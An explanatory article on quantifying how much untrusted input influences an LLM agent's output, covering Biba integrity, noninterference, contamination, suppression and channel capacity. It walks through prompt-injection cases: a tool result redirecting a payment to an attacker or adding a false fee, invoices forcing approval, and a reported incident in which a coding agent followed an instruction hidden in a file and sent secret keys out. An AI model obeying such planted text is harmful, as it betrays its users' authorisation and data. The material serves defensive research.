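# Measuring how much untrusted input influences a language model's output

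## What is prompt injection, and why measure influence by degree?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as part of its instructions. When these models were used only for conversation, the usual harm was an improper reply. Developers have since connected them to email, files, web search and payment systems, so the planted text can now cause a transfer of money.

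### A payment to Alice

A language model that can call tools of this sort is an agent. It works in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer supplies a system message with standing instructions, and the user adds a request. The model reads both and outputs either a reply or a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments. The surrounding program executes the call, appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to prompt injection to the fact that instructions and tool results share one context, with only textual separators between them, and the model processes it all as a single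 sequence.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Alice. The request does not include Alice's account number, so the agent calls a banking tool, reads the number in the result and issues the transfer. An attacker who can write into that result could replace Alice's name and account number with Mallory's. If the agent then pays Mallory, the attack has worked. The honest and malicious cases look very similar because the tool has to influence the transfer in both, since the agent cannot pay anyone without an account number. But the tool never gains authority over who receives the money, because the user chose Alice.

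The malicious case is an indirect prompt injection, in which text from a third party makes the model act against what its user authorised. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect injection across a range of applications in 2023, and attackers have since used it against deployed products. One of the eleven real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) began with an instruction hidden in a code file. The programming agent Claude Code followed it, read secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out inside an internet address lookup, using a command that required no human approval.

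Let T be the trusted input, meaning the developer's instructions and the user's request. Let U be the untrusted input, meaning any text that someone else may have written, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Let Y be the output that others rely on, which here is the transfer with its payee, account number and amount. U's influence on Y is authorised dependence when the request requires or permits it, as with Alice's account number.

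A prompt injection can be partial, shifting the output away from what the user authorised without taking it over completely. For example, a tool result might return Alice's real number but add that such transfers carry a 2 per cent handling charge, and the agent might then send $102 instead of $100. It is hard to say what went wrong here without some notion of how much the untrusted input U changed the output Y.

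### Integrity and Biba's rule

Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, which concerns where secrets go, from integrity, which concerns what valuable data comes from. The stolen keys were a loss of confidentiality, while the payment to Mallory is a loss of integrity even if the attacker learned nothing.

The classic integrity rule, named after K. J. Biba, comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The rule assigns an integrity level to every active program and every stored object. Under the strict policy, a program may read only objects at its own level or above, write only to objects at its own level or below, and call only programs at its own level or below. Information therefore never moves to a higher level, even through a chain of reads and writes, because each reader is at or below the level of what it read,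 and each object written is at or below the level of its writer.

MITRE described this policy as the dual of the military secrecy rules, which kept information from flowing down from secret to public. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" turns the secrecy rules into this policy, so Li, Mao and Zdancewic use a single formula for both in *Information Integrity Policies*. The duality is useful because researchers had spent decades measuring how many bits of a secret leak out of a program before anyone worried about agents. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider took the dual of the leakage measure to define contamination, the amount of untrusted information in trusted output. Its companion measure, suppression, has no counterpart in confidentiality.

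### Noninterference

Biba's rule governs reads and writes. A later condition, which Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits to Goguen and Meseguer, leaves the mechanism aside and looks only at results. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later observes. Rushby's formal test runs a machine on a sequence of actions, runs it again after deleting the actions of the party that ought to have no influence, and requires the same output both times. For a deterministic program f that computes Y from T and U, the version in Li and colleagues' paper comes to this:

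f(t, u) = f(t, u′) for every trusted input t and every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′.

A language model does not compute one fixed output. It produces a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually draws from these at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The condition therefore has to compare distributions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of programs that call a model, takes as its starting point the standard probabilistic form, in which equivalent inputs must yield equivalent output distributions. For the agent this means:

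P(y | t, u) = P(y | t, u′) for every output y, every t, and every pair u and u′.

Noninterference requires the output probabilities to be exactly equal, which is a strict condition for a language model. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from all the text before it, then converts the scores into probabilities, all above zero. Changing a word in a document will generally change the scores, if only in a distant decimal place. Suppose the agent pays Alice with probability 0.97 after one harmless tool result, and with probability 0.96 after another that opens with "Hello" instead of "Dear". Noninterference fails, just as it would if Mallory's version lowered the probability to 0.02. Because the condition can only hold or fail, it doesn't distinguish the small change from the large one.

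Always taking the most probable token would hide many of the small shifts, but the condition would still be too strict. If two honest banking tools hold different numbers for Alice, the agent must make a different transfer depending on which tool it reads, and an agent that ignored the difference would be useless. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues more generally that untrusted sources may hold information the task needs, so blocking all their influence can make the task fail. Li and colleagues had already called pure noninterference too restrictive for ordinary programs that read from the internet.

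One way to soften the condition is to measure how much the output probabilities differ instead of requiring them to be equal. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) expresses probabilistic noninterference through the worst-case difference in output probability between runs that should look the same. On the invented figures above, the change of greeting scores 0.01 and the attack scores 0.95, so the attack correctly ranks higher. But a difference in probability can't exceed 1, so an attacker who can switch the payment between two accounts and one who can direct it to any account in the country may both score close to 1, although the second has far more power.

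### How taint spreads

Working systems rarely test noninterference directly. Instead, they track taint, a yes-or-no mark on each value that derives from untrusted input, and pass the mark on to whatever the program computes from that value. In ordinary software, people can often see which variables went into a result. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model, so according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the safe assumption is that the output is tainted if anything the model read was tainted.

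Costa and colleagues show what this does to a simple agent. The user's request is trusted, but the banking tool's result is untrusted. Once the program appends that result, the entire conversation counts as untrusted, along with every later tool call the model produces. A policy that allows consequential calls only from a trusted conversation will therefore block the payment to Alice as well as the payment to Mallory.

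Their own system, FIDES, reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model does not read. The model can then order a transfer "to the number in that variable" without untrusted text entering its conversation. This helps a good deal when the untrusted value is harmless. For instance, one of their example policies allows the body of a message to be untrusted if the recipient is trusted. Alice's payment would violate such a policy because the untrusted value is the recipient's account number. Somebody has to decide that this flow is acceptable. Li and colleagues call this decision endorsement and give a valid digital signature as a possible ground for it. The step that makes the decision is an endorsement check.

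MITRE's report considered a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program's trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. It warned that if the levels of objects can drop too, careless behaviour will leave everything at the lowest level. It also sketched a variant that blocks nothing and records a corruption level for each object. This is perhaps the earliest graded measure of untrusted influence, but it is the wrong measure for an agent because it records only the rank of the least trustworthy source that could have contributed, not how much that source contributed.

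*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided among five agents. It measures the loss from restrictive labels as the share of calls that introduce such a label or run under one. The baseline is an ideal layout in which any two agents that need each other's results communicate directly. When four of the 20 calls introduce the label, routing everything through a central hub adds about 5 percentage points to the loss, and arranging the agents in a ring adds about 3. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduces the loss, but no layout eliminates it. The simulation involves no language model and assumes that labels always spread in full, so it measures the loss under that cautious rule but not how much influence actually passes.

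*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to find out how much untrusted input influences a model's output. The first replaces the yes-or-no label with an estimate of how much information an output carries about each source. The second is to intervene on the input by removing or altering a piece of text to see how the agent's actions change. The third applies such interventions to the model's internals, with the aim of extracting a faithful step-by-step account of how the model works, through which labels could be tracked. The amount of influence is usually measured in bits.

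### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average amount of information one gains by learning its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which one quantity removes from another:

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U),

where H(Y | U) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once U is known. If an agent answers "yes" exactly when a fair coin described in a document came up heads, the document and the answer share 1 bit. If the agent ignores the coin, they share 0.

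Conditional mutual information, I(U; Y | T), measures how much Y reveals about U to someone who already knows T. Clarkson and Schneider show why the condition matters with an example. Let T and U be two fair coin flips, and let Y be "yes" when they differ and "no" when they match. Y alone reveals nothing about U, so I(U; Y) is 0. Anyone who knows T can work out U from Y, so I(U; Y | T) is 1 bit. An agent's output likewise depends on the request and the document together, so a measure that leaves out the request can be 0 even when the document fully determines the output for a given request.

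All three quantities depend on how often each value occurs. Imagine that one tool result in a hundred names Mallory and that the agent obeys every time. The mutual information between the result and the choice of payee is only 0.08 bits, because the outcome was seldom in doubt. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing the input:

C(t) = max over p(u) of I(U; Y | T = t).

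Here the capacity is 1 bit, no matter how rare attackers are. It can't be higher because the only possible outputs are "Alice" and "Mallory". Costa and colleagues use the same reasoning when they let an untrusted source supply a yes-or-no answer, because this limits its influence to 1 bit.

Capacity is zero for every t exactly when the strict condition, probabilistic noninterference, holds. If two documents lead to different output distributions, choosing between them by a coin toss sends some information, and if no two do, nothing gets through. When the condition fails, capacity measures how much information can get through. With the earlier figures, if a fair coin chooses between the two documents in each pair, whether Alice gets paid carries about 0.0005 bits about the choice between the two greetings and about 0.83 bits about the choice between the honest result and Mallory's.

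### What a useful measure should do

A measure should rank attacks above harmless use, but this is harder than the last comparison suggests, because that comparison set an attack against a trivial change of wording. The attack loses its advantage when compared with an honest lookup. If all ten-digit account numbers are equally likely, each carries about 33 bits, whether the account belongs to Alice or to Mallory. Ahad and colleagues found a related difficulty in a different kind of measure when they moved the number from the user's message to a tool result and changed nothing else. The usual tests may not expose such a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that many defences seem effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent reads, in tasks where the prompt already specifies everything. A fair test has to include tasks that require the agent to act on what it finds.

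The ranking must also remain reliable against an attacker who knows about it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a threat model that it describes as now standard, in which the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the defence, and can retry and optimise against it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 used automated search to find effective text, while evaluations of defences still relied on hand-written templates. A low score on those templates is weak evidence about text that an attacker has tuned to keep the score low.

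Agents act in many steps, so the influence measured at each step should add up to the total, but measurements in bits do not always do this. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that reveals the last bit of a fixed untrusted value on its first run and the last two bits on its second. Adding the two runs gives 3 bits, which overstates the influence, because the second run repeats the bit revealed by the first and the total is only 2. Addition can also understate influence when inputs work together. *The Devil is in the Context* describes attackers who split an instruction into complementary pieces and place them in separate inputs for the agent to combine. Similarly, if the output depends on whether two fair, untrusted coins match, each coin alone shares 0 bits with the output, but the pair shares 1 bit.

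Finally, the measure must be computable, preferably before any money is transferred. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible documents of 100 tokens, and capacity is defined over all of them. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, regard exact mutual information as intractable for large models and estimate it only for small disturbances around the text present. This conflicts with the need for robustness, because an adaptive attacker can submit a document that looks nothing like that text.

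## What do contamination and suppression measure?

Untrusted input can damage an output by adding information that doesn't belong there or by destroying information that should be there. Clarkson and Schneider measure the addition as contamination and the loss as suppression, both in bits. They defined these measures in a 2010 conference paper. In the 2014 journal version, they divide suppression into two forms, which makes three measures in total.

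### Definitions

Contamination is the amount that a user who knows T can learn about U from Y. For a single run with inputs t and u and output y, it is

C₁ = log₂ [ P(u, y | t) / (P(u | t) P(y | t)) ],

which compares how often u and y occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. The average of C₁ over all runs is the conditional mutual information I(U; Y | T). Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a monitor could track the single-run figure while a program is running, and that an analysis of the code might put a bound on the average in advance.

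Y can reveal something about U only if U affected it, so the amount revealed serves as a measure of the effect. This is why damage can be measured by what a user learns, even though learning about the attacker does the user no harm.

For suppression, a sender supplies T, and a receiver who sees only Y tries to infer T. Channel suppression is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about T, H(T | Y). Channel transmission is the information about T that gets through, I(T; Y). The two always add up to H(T).

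Three example programs show that the measures are distinct. Each is meant to output t unchanged. Suppose t and u are fair coin flips, written 0 or 1, and n is a random bit the program generates. Xor gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

| Output | Contamination (bits) | Channel suppression (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| the pair (t, u) | 1 | 0 |
| t xor n | 0 | 1 |
| t xor u | 1 | 1 |

The pair (t, u) contains everything about t, so no information about t is suppressed. It is still contaminated even if the user discards u, because contamination depends only on what the output contains. The output t xor n contains no information about t for the receiver, but no attacker caused this. The output t xor u is only one bit but scores 1 on both measures, because contamination measures how much information the attacker put in, while suppression measures how much of the sender's information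 was lost.

Since t xor n and t xor u lose the same amount for different reasons, Clarkson and Schneider define attacker-controlled suppression as the gap between the most and the least that an attacker can cause:

max over p(u) of H(T | Y) − min over p(u) of H(T | Y).

The attacker controls 0 bits of suppression in t xor n and 1 bit in t xor u. Another example is a two-bit program in which noise scrambles one bit of the message and the attacker's input can scramble both. Suppression is 2 bits if the attacker chooses u at random, but only the 1 bit caused by noise if the attacker always sends 00, so the attacker controls 1 bit.

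Most programs are not meant to repeat their input, so program suppression compares the actual output Y with the correct output Y\*, which a specification computes from T alone. Program suppression is H(Y\* | Y), the information about the correct output that the actual output fails to convey. Program transmission, I(Y\*; Y), is the information that it does convey. Channel suppression is the special case in which the correct output is T itself.

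For example, a program might be meant to add up ten array elements, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a programming error makes it skip the first element, it suppresses 1 bit, the entropy of that element. If it instead reads one element too many, and the attacker has left a random 0 or 1 in the extra memory location, suppression is about 0.93 bits. It is slightly below 1 because a few totals reveal the attacker's bit. For instance, the total can be 0 only if every element, including the attacker's, was 0.

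### Why suppression has no counterpart in confidentiality

Replacing integrity labels with secrecy labels turns contamination back into leakage. The same change turns program suppression into the amount of information about the correct public output that the actual public output fails to reveal. This quantity is unrelated to secrecy, since a program that garbles its public output may leak everything or nothing. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that suppression does not seem to have a dual.

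Channel suppression trades off exactly against leakage, the loss of confidentiality. If a program takes a secret as its only input and publishes part of it, leakage plus channel suppression equals the information in the secret. For example, if all that anyone knows about a person is that they were born in 1865, their exact birth date carries about 8.5 bits. Publishing only the month and year leaks 3.6 of those bits and suppresses 4.9. For the same reason, a database that hides more about individuals is less informative to researchers.

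### An agent that approves invoices

The definitions carry over to an agent that approves or rejects invoices. Suppose the company's own purchase records settle the correct answer, and that "approve" and "reject" are equally likely to be correct. Half the invoices, chosen at random, carry an injection that forces the agent to approve. It answers correctly on the rest. Let T be the correct answer, so that channel and program suppression coincide, and let U be a single bit that records whether the injection is present. The four combinations are equally likely:

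| Correct answer | Injection | Agent's answer | Contamination (bits) | Suppression (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | no | approve | 0 | 0.585 |
| approve | yes | approve | 0 | 0.585 |
| reject | no | reject | 1 | 0 |
| reject | yes | approve | 1 | 1.585 |

When the correct answer is "approve", the agent approves with or without the injection, so its answer gives no information about U. When the correct answer is "reject", the agent approves half the time, always because of the injection. In both of those rows, C₁ is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 1. The average over the four rows is 0.5 bits.

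To work out suppression, we start with a receiver who sees only the agent's answer. "Reject" appears only when it is correct, so the receiver is certain and the loss is 0. "Approve" appears in three rows and is correct in two of them, so the receiver gives it a 2/3 chance of being right. The loss is −log₂(2/3) = 0.585 when "Approve" is right and −log₂(1/3) = 1.585 when it is wrong. The average over the four rows is (0.585 + 0.585 + 0 + 1.585) / 4, or about 0.69 bits.

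The honest rejection of a clean invoice scores the same 1 bit of contamination as the forced approval of a bad one, because the absence of an injection affected the answer as much as its presence did. A monitor that flagged every high C₁ would therefore flag half of the clean invoices.

The averages behave strangely once the attack changes:

| Attack | Wrong answers | Contamination (bits) | Suppression (bits) |
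|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| forces "approve" on a random 10% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| forces "approve" on a random 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| forces "approve" on a random 90% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| forces "approve" on all | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| forces "approve" on exactly those due for rejection | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| reverses a random 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| reverses all | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Contamination is the same when 10 per cent of invoices carry the injection as when 90 per cent do, although the larger attack causes nine times as many wrong answers. When every invoice carries it, contamination falls to 0, because U never varies and the output cannot convey any information about it. Suppression correctly reflects this attack as a loss of the full 1 bit, because an agent that approves every invoice conveys nothing about which ones are good.

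A sensible attacker would put injections only in invoices due for rejection, since the others will be paid anyway. Half the invoices then carry an injection and the agent obeys all of them, but contamination is still 0. Anyone who knows the correct answer already knows whether the injection is there, so the agent's answer adds no information. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh explain in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs* why the definition takes the trusted input T as known. If the attacker copies T and the program outputs T, plain mutual information between U and Y would be high although the attacker had no effect. Taking T as known avoids this error, but it also hides the influence of an attacker who adapts to T. Channel capacity does not depend on how the attacker chooses invoices, and for this agent it is 1 bit whenever the correct answer is "reject".

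### When every answer is wrong

The last row of the table is the most troubling because every answer is wrong, yet both measures are 0. Contamination is 0 because the attack never varies, and mutual information with a constant is always 0. Suppression is 0 because someone who knows about the reversal can recover the correct answers by swapping "approve" and "reject".

Clarkson and Schneider intended their measure to work this way. They do not count any loss if a program outputs the correct bits in reverse order, or combines them with a known constant, because a user who knows how the program works can recover the original. This makes sense for a communication channel, where sender and receiver can agree on a code. But an accounts department doesn't know that an attacker has reversed its agent's answers, and payment software that acts on the word "approve" doesn't decode the answer first.

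Both measures can miss milder attacks in the same way. If the payment agent adds the false 2 per cent handling charge to every transfer, dividing by 1.02 recovers the correct amount, so program suppression is 0. If every tool result also contains the same false claim, contamination is 0 too.

Suppression also can't detect errors when the correct output is always the same, a corner case that Clarkson and Schneider note. If the specification is to output 42 whatever the input, Y\* has no entropy, so no program can suppress information about it. The same is true if every invoice in a batch should be rejected. If an attack made the agent approve them all, program suppression would still be 0. Contamination would be above 0 only if some of the invoices did not contain the attack.

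### Do beliefs repair the measures?

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the true frequencies of everything, including attacks. Clarkson and Schneider also give versions in which the observer may be mistaken. These build on earlier work by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider. *Belief in Information Flow* measures a belief's distance from the truth as −log₂ b, where b is the probability the belief assigned to what was actually true. Information flows when an observation brings the belief closer to the truth.

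Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that copies a secret bit with probability 0.99 and flips it otherwise. If the program flips the bit, an observer who started out at 50–50 becomes 99 per cent confident of the wrong value. The observer's uncertainty has fallen by 0.92 bits, which a measure based on uncertainty would count as information gained. But the observer's distance from the truth has risen from 1 bit to 6.64, so the belief-based measure gives a flow of −5.64 bits, which they call misinformation.

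Suppose an accountant thinks that each answer on the reversed invoices has a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, when in fact all of them are. Belief-based suppression and contamination both detect the attack in this case. After reading "approve", the accountant gives the correct answer, "reject", a probability of 0.01. Belief-based suppression is therefore −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits on every invoice, and transmission is −5.64 bits. Belief-based contamination is also 6.64 bits if the accountant looks up the correct answer and discovers the reversal. Both figures exceed the 1 bit in the decision because correcting a very wrong belief takes a lot of information.

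However, belief-based figures mostly measure how surprised the victim would be. An accountant who thought 10 per cent of answers were reversed would lose 3.32 bits per invoice, while one who thought half were reversed would lose 1 bit, even though the attack and the wrong answers are the same. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when the observer's beliefs match the true frequencies, the average belief-based figure equals the original measure. The score therefore returns to 0 for an accountant who knows that every answer is reversed.

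At the other extreme, someone who is certain that the agent is honest assigns the truth a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by requiring every possibility to have at least some fixed fraction of the probability it would have if all were equally likely. Payment software has no beliefs, but it acts as if it were certain. If it counts as certain, a single wrong answer makes the loss infinite, and the measure no longer distinguishes degrees. The constant specification also remains a problem, because a receiver who knows it already knows the correct output and so cannot be mistaken.

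In *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone later combined beliefs with min-entropy, which measures the chance of guessing a value correctly in one attempt. Min-entropy alone would not help with the invoices, because someone who knows about the reversal guesses correctly every time.

### Computing the measures for small programs

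Clarkson and Schneider defined contamination and suppression but gave no general method for calculating them. Chothia and colleagues supplied one for programs written in a small language they designed. The programmer marks variables as trusted inputs, untrusted inputs or trusted outputs, and gives each input a probability distribution. Their tool, CH-IMP-IQ, follows every possible execution and records the marked values. From the end states, it gets the joint probability of every combination of t, u and y, which it uses to compute both measures exactly, apart from rounding.

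They also show that contamination equals I(U; T, Y) − I(U; T), although their theorem has a plus sign where the derivation gives a minus. If the attacker's input is independent of T, the second term is zero, and existing tools for measuring leaks can calculate contamination. If the attacker tailors the input to T, those tools will overstate it.

One of their examples parallels the reversed invoices. It is a broadcast of four cells, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. An error, which they treat as untrusted input, may add 1 to any cell. Both measures rise with the probability of an error, then fall as errors become certain, because a reader who knows that every cell is 1 too high can subtract the 1. Under the definitions, contamination peaks at 4 bits and suppression at 2 bits, when errors have probability one half.

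They then tried a simple repair. A cell with the value 2 must contain an error, so the program changed every 2 to a 1. This reduced contamination but increased suppression, because a reader could no longer infer from a 2 that the original value was 1. After the repair, each cell behaves exactly like the invoice agent, because an error forces a 1 just as the injection forces "approve". At an error probability of one half, the four cells together have 2 bits of contamination and about 2.75 bits of suppression. A filter that removes the visible traces of an attack can therefore reduce contamination while making the output less useful. A better repair used row and column totals that the program had computed before any errors occurred. It corrected all errors except those that occurred in pairs, and both measures fell substantially.

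Another example simulates banks rigging Libor, a reference interest rate based on the average of banks' own estimates. The true rate, which is the trusted input, is a whole number from 1 to 4. Four banks each estimate it exactly or miss by 1 in either direction, with equal probability. One of them is corrupt and tries to push the result up or down. The direction it chooses is the untrusted input. Chothia and colleagues also measured how much the reported rates leak about which bank is corrupt.

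| Corrupt bank's strategy | Suppression (bits) | Contamination (bits) | Leakage of its identity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports honestly | 0.487 | 0 | 0 |
| always reports 1 or 4 | 1.083 | 0.789 | 1.32 |
| shifts its estimate by 1 | 0.687 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| shifts by 1 unless that would stand out | 0.648 | 0.171 | 0.108 |

The honest banks' mistakes already suppress 0.487 bits, so only the excess over that figure is due to the attack. The measures work well here, ranking the strategies sensibly and showing that the bank loses only a little influence by avoiding reports that stand out. But unlike in the invoice attacks, the attacker's aim in this model varies at random from run to run, and the modellers know its distribution.

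The tool handles programs with 2¹² (about 4,000) states in seconds and 2²² (about 4 million) overnight. There are nearly 12 million strings of five lower-case letters, so even a one-word document could exceed that limit.

### What stands in the way for free text

Program suppression needs a specification that gives one correct output for each trusted input, so faster computers alone would not make these measures applicable to an agent that writes free text. A request to summarise an email has many acceptable answers. Those answers also depend on the email, which is untrusted, whereas Clarkson and Schneider's specification takes only T as input. The invoice example avoided this problem by assuming that the purchase records determine the correct decision in every case. If the agent had to read the amount from the invoice, even its correct decisions would count as contamination.

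Chothia and colleagues address the problem of multiple acceptable answers by letting the specification be a probability distribution over outputs. Their measure of lost integrity is the average over trusted inputs of the relative entropy between what the program does and what the specification allows:

Σ p(t) Σ P(y | t) log₂ [ P(y | t) / P\*(y | t) ],

where P\* is the specified distribution. They compare the distributions separately for each t because the overall frequencies can match even when the individual answers are wrong. An agent that reverses every decision still approves half the invoices.

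This measure compares the answers themselves, so it counts an error even if someone could undo it. Suppose the specification tolerates 1 per cent wrong answers, and the agent makes no mistakes of its own. The measure is then 1.17 bits when an attack forces "approve" on half the invoices, 3.33 bits when it forces "approve" on all of them, and 6.64 bits when it reverses every answer. This order now matches the number of wrong answers. But the figures depend heavily on the tolerance, and a tolerance of zero leaves the measure undefined for any agent that makes a mistake. The formula also does not contain U, so it cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary incompetence without a comparison against the agent's performance on clean documents.

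Measuring contamination also requires knowing the input distribution. The 0.5 bits of contamination in the invoice example followed from the assumption that half the invoices were malicious. Nobody knows this proportion for next month's email, and attackers can change it at any time.

Code generation is a more favourable case because benchmarks provide a set of tasks and a reference solution to each. Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, defines a model's "Capacity" as the mutual information between the reference solution and the code the model generates. This has the same form as program transmission, with the reference solution in the role of Y\*, although Tai's discussion of related work does not mention Clarkson and Schneider. Capacity in this sense is unrelated to channel capacity, since it involves no maximum over inputs.

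Tai estimates this quantity from a language model's internal representation of the code, not from the code itself. The procedure feeds each piece of code back through the model, compresses the resulting representation to eight numbers, and trains a small neural network to estimate the mutual information. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the estimates are about 2.4 bits for the model CodeLlama-7B and 3.3 bits for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These estimates depend heavily on the procedure. On samples of 50 problems, averaging the representation over all tokens instead of using only the last token's raised CodeLlama's estimate from 4.4 to 7.8 bits.

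Tai cautions that these are not true Shannon entropies over the benchmark's problems, and the results support this. A second quantity, "Retention", is the mutual information between the code from the original prompt and the code from an altered version of it. With 164 equally likely problems, it could not exceed log₂ 164, or about 7.4 bits, but one estimate for CodeLlama is 19.8 bits.

Exact values would bring back the difficulty with reversed answers. A model that replied to each HumanEval problem with only the problem's number would achieve the highest possible transmission, because the number identifies the reference solution, yet every reply would fail the benchmark's unit tests. Capacity also uses only the code the model writes for the original prompt, so it describes performance on untampered input. The equivalent of program suppression under attack would be the uncertainty about the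 reference solution that remains after seeing the code the model writes for the altered prompt. Retention does not measure this, because it compares the model's two outputs with each other, and a model that writes the same wrong program both times can score well.

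## How many bits of control can an attacker have?

Contamination depends on how often each untrusted input occurs, which an attacker can change at will. Channel capacity suits this setting better because it assumes the inputs occur with the frequencies that send the most information.

### Counting the values an attacker can produce

For a deterministic program, capacity comes down to counting. Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, use this to define an attacker's influence over a value in a program. Once t and u are fixed, the output is certain, so the mutual information between U and Y is simply the entropy of Y. If the attacker can produce N different outputs, that entropy is greatest when all N are equally likely. The attacker can arrange this by finding one input for each output and picking among those inputs at random. Influence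 is therefore

log₂ N,

where N is the size of the feasible value set, the set of outputs that some untrusted input can produce for the given t.

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number from the network and uses it to compute a memory address. If the number is below 16, the program adds it to a fixed base address; otherwise it uses the base address alone. The attacker can send over 4 billion different numbers but can produce only 16 addresses, so the attacker has 4 bits of influence. Without the check, it would be 32 bits. Taint tracking would mark the address as untrusted in both cases.

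Suppose a program sets all 32 bits of its output to 1 if the attacker's number is even, and to 0 if it is odd. Every bit of the output depends on the attacker, but only two outputs are possible, so the influence is 1 bit. If taint tracking follows only copying and arithmetic, it misses the dependence, because the program never copies the number into the output. If it also follows branches, it marks all 32 bits, which overstates the influence.

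Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so Newsome and colleagues translate its computation into a logical formula and give that to a solver, a tool that finds values satisfying a set of constraints. The solver finds one feasible output. They add a constraint that excludes it, run the solver again, and repeat until no feasible output remains. The number of outputs found is N. Counting millions of outputs this way would take far too long, so they estimate the size of large sets by sampling. For instance, if the solver finds that about 1 in 64 randomly chosen 32-bit values is feasible, the set has about 2²⁶ members and the influence is about 26 bits.

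The measure was tested on network servers, including ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked. A taint tracker raises an alarm when network data affects the address of the next instruction, because attackers take over programs this way. But network data can also affect that address legitimately, for example when a field in a request selects one routine from a short table. In the legitimate cases, the data had at most 4.17 bits of influence, which corresponds to 18 possible addresses. In the attacks it had about 26 bits, or some 67 million addresses, so a threshold anywhere between the two values would have separated the attacks from the legitimate cases.

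The gap is wide because an ordinary server jumps to very few addresses, while a hijacked one can jump to almost any. If the address an attacker needed were equally likely to be any 32-bit value, a set of 18 would contain it about once in 240 million cases. Real addresses are not spread evenly, and Newsome and colleagues caution that a small set of values may still contain a dangerous one. For example, one of 18 legitimate routines might delete a user's files.

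McCamant and Ernst's project page, *Quantitative information flow measurement*, describes another way to calculate a bound. They represent one execution as a network of pipes, each with a limited capacity in bits, and calculate the maximum flow from the inputs to the outputs. Ordinary taint tracking is equivalent to checking whether any path connects the two. In the even-or-odd program, the input can affect the output only through a one-bit test, so the maximum flow is 1 bit no matter how many output bits depend on that test. The method may overestimate capacity but never underestimates it. They built it to track secrets, but marking untrusted inputs instead of secret ones turns the result into a bound on influence.

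### Average flow and the worst case

Two programs can transmit similar amounts of information on average but give an adversary very different powers. Smith shows this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) with two programs that leak a secret 32-bit number, where all values are equally likely. One program publishes the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes 1. The other always publishes the last 5 bits.

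| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| publishes multiples of 8 in full | 4.2 | 1 in 8 | 29 |
| publishes the last 5 bits | 5 | 1 in 134 million | 5 |

Mutual information ranks the second program as slightly worse, even though the first reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. Mutual information averages over all runs, and the first program reveals almost nothing in the other seven-eighths.

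Smith therefore starts from the adversary's best chance of guessing the secret in one try, which he calls its vulnerability:

V(X) = max over x of p(x).

After the adversary sees the output, the average chance becomes

V(X | Y) = Σ over y of max over x of p(x, y).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)], the number of times the output doubles the adversary's chance of guessing X. For the first program, the chance rises from 1 in 2³² to 1 in 2³, which is 29 doublings.

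Smith's adversary sees an output and guesses the input, whereas a prompt injector chooses the input to get a particular output. His example can be adapted to integrity by treating the 32-bit number as untrusted input. If the number is random, the first program lets through 4.2 bits and the second 5 bits. An attacker who can choose the number can make the first program output any of about half a billion values by sending multiples of 8, but can get only 32 values from the second. The programs' capacities, 29 bits and 5 bits, correctly rank the first as giving the attacker more control.

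These capacities equal the min-entropy leakages in the table. Smith proves that the two are always equal when the program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, though he wonders whether this is just a coincidence. The equality fails for programs that make random choices, as language models usually do.

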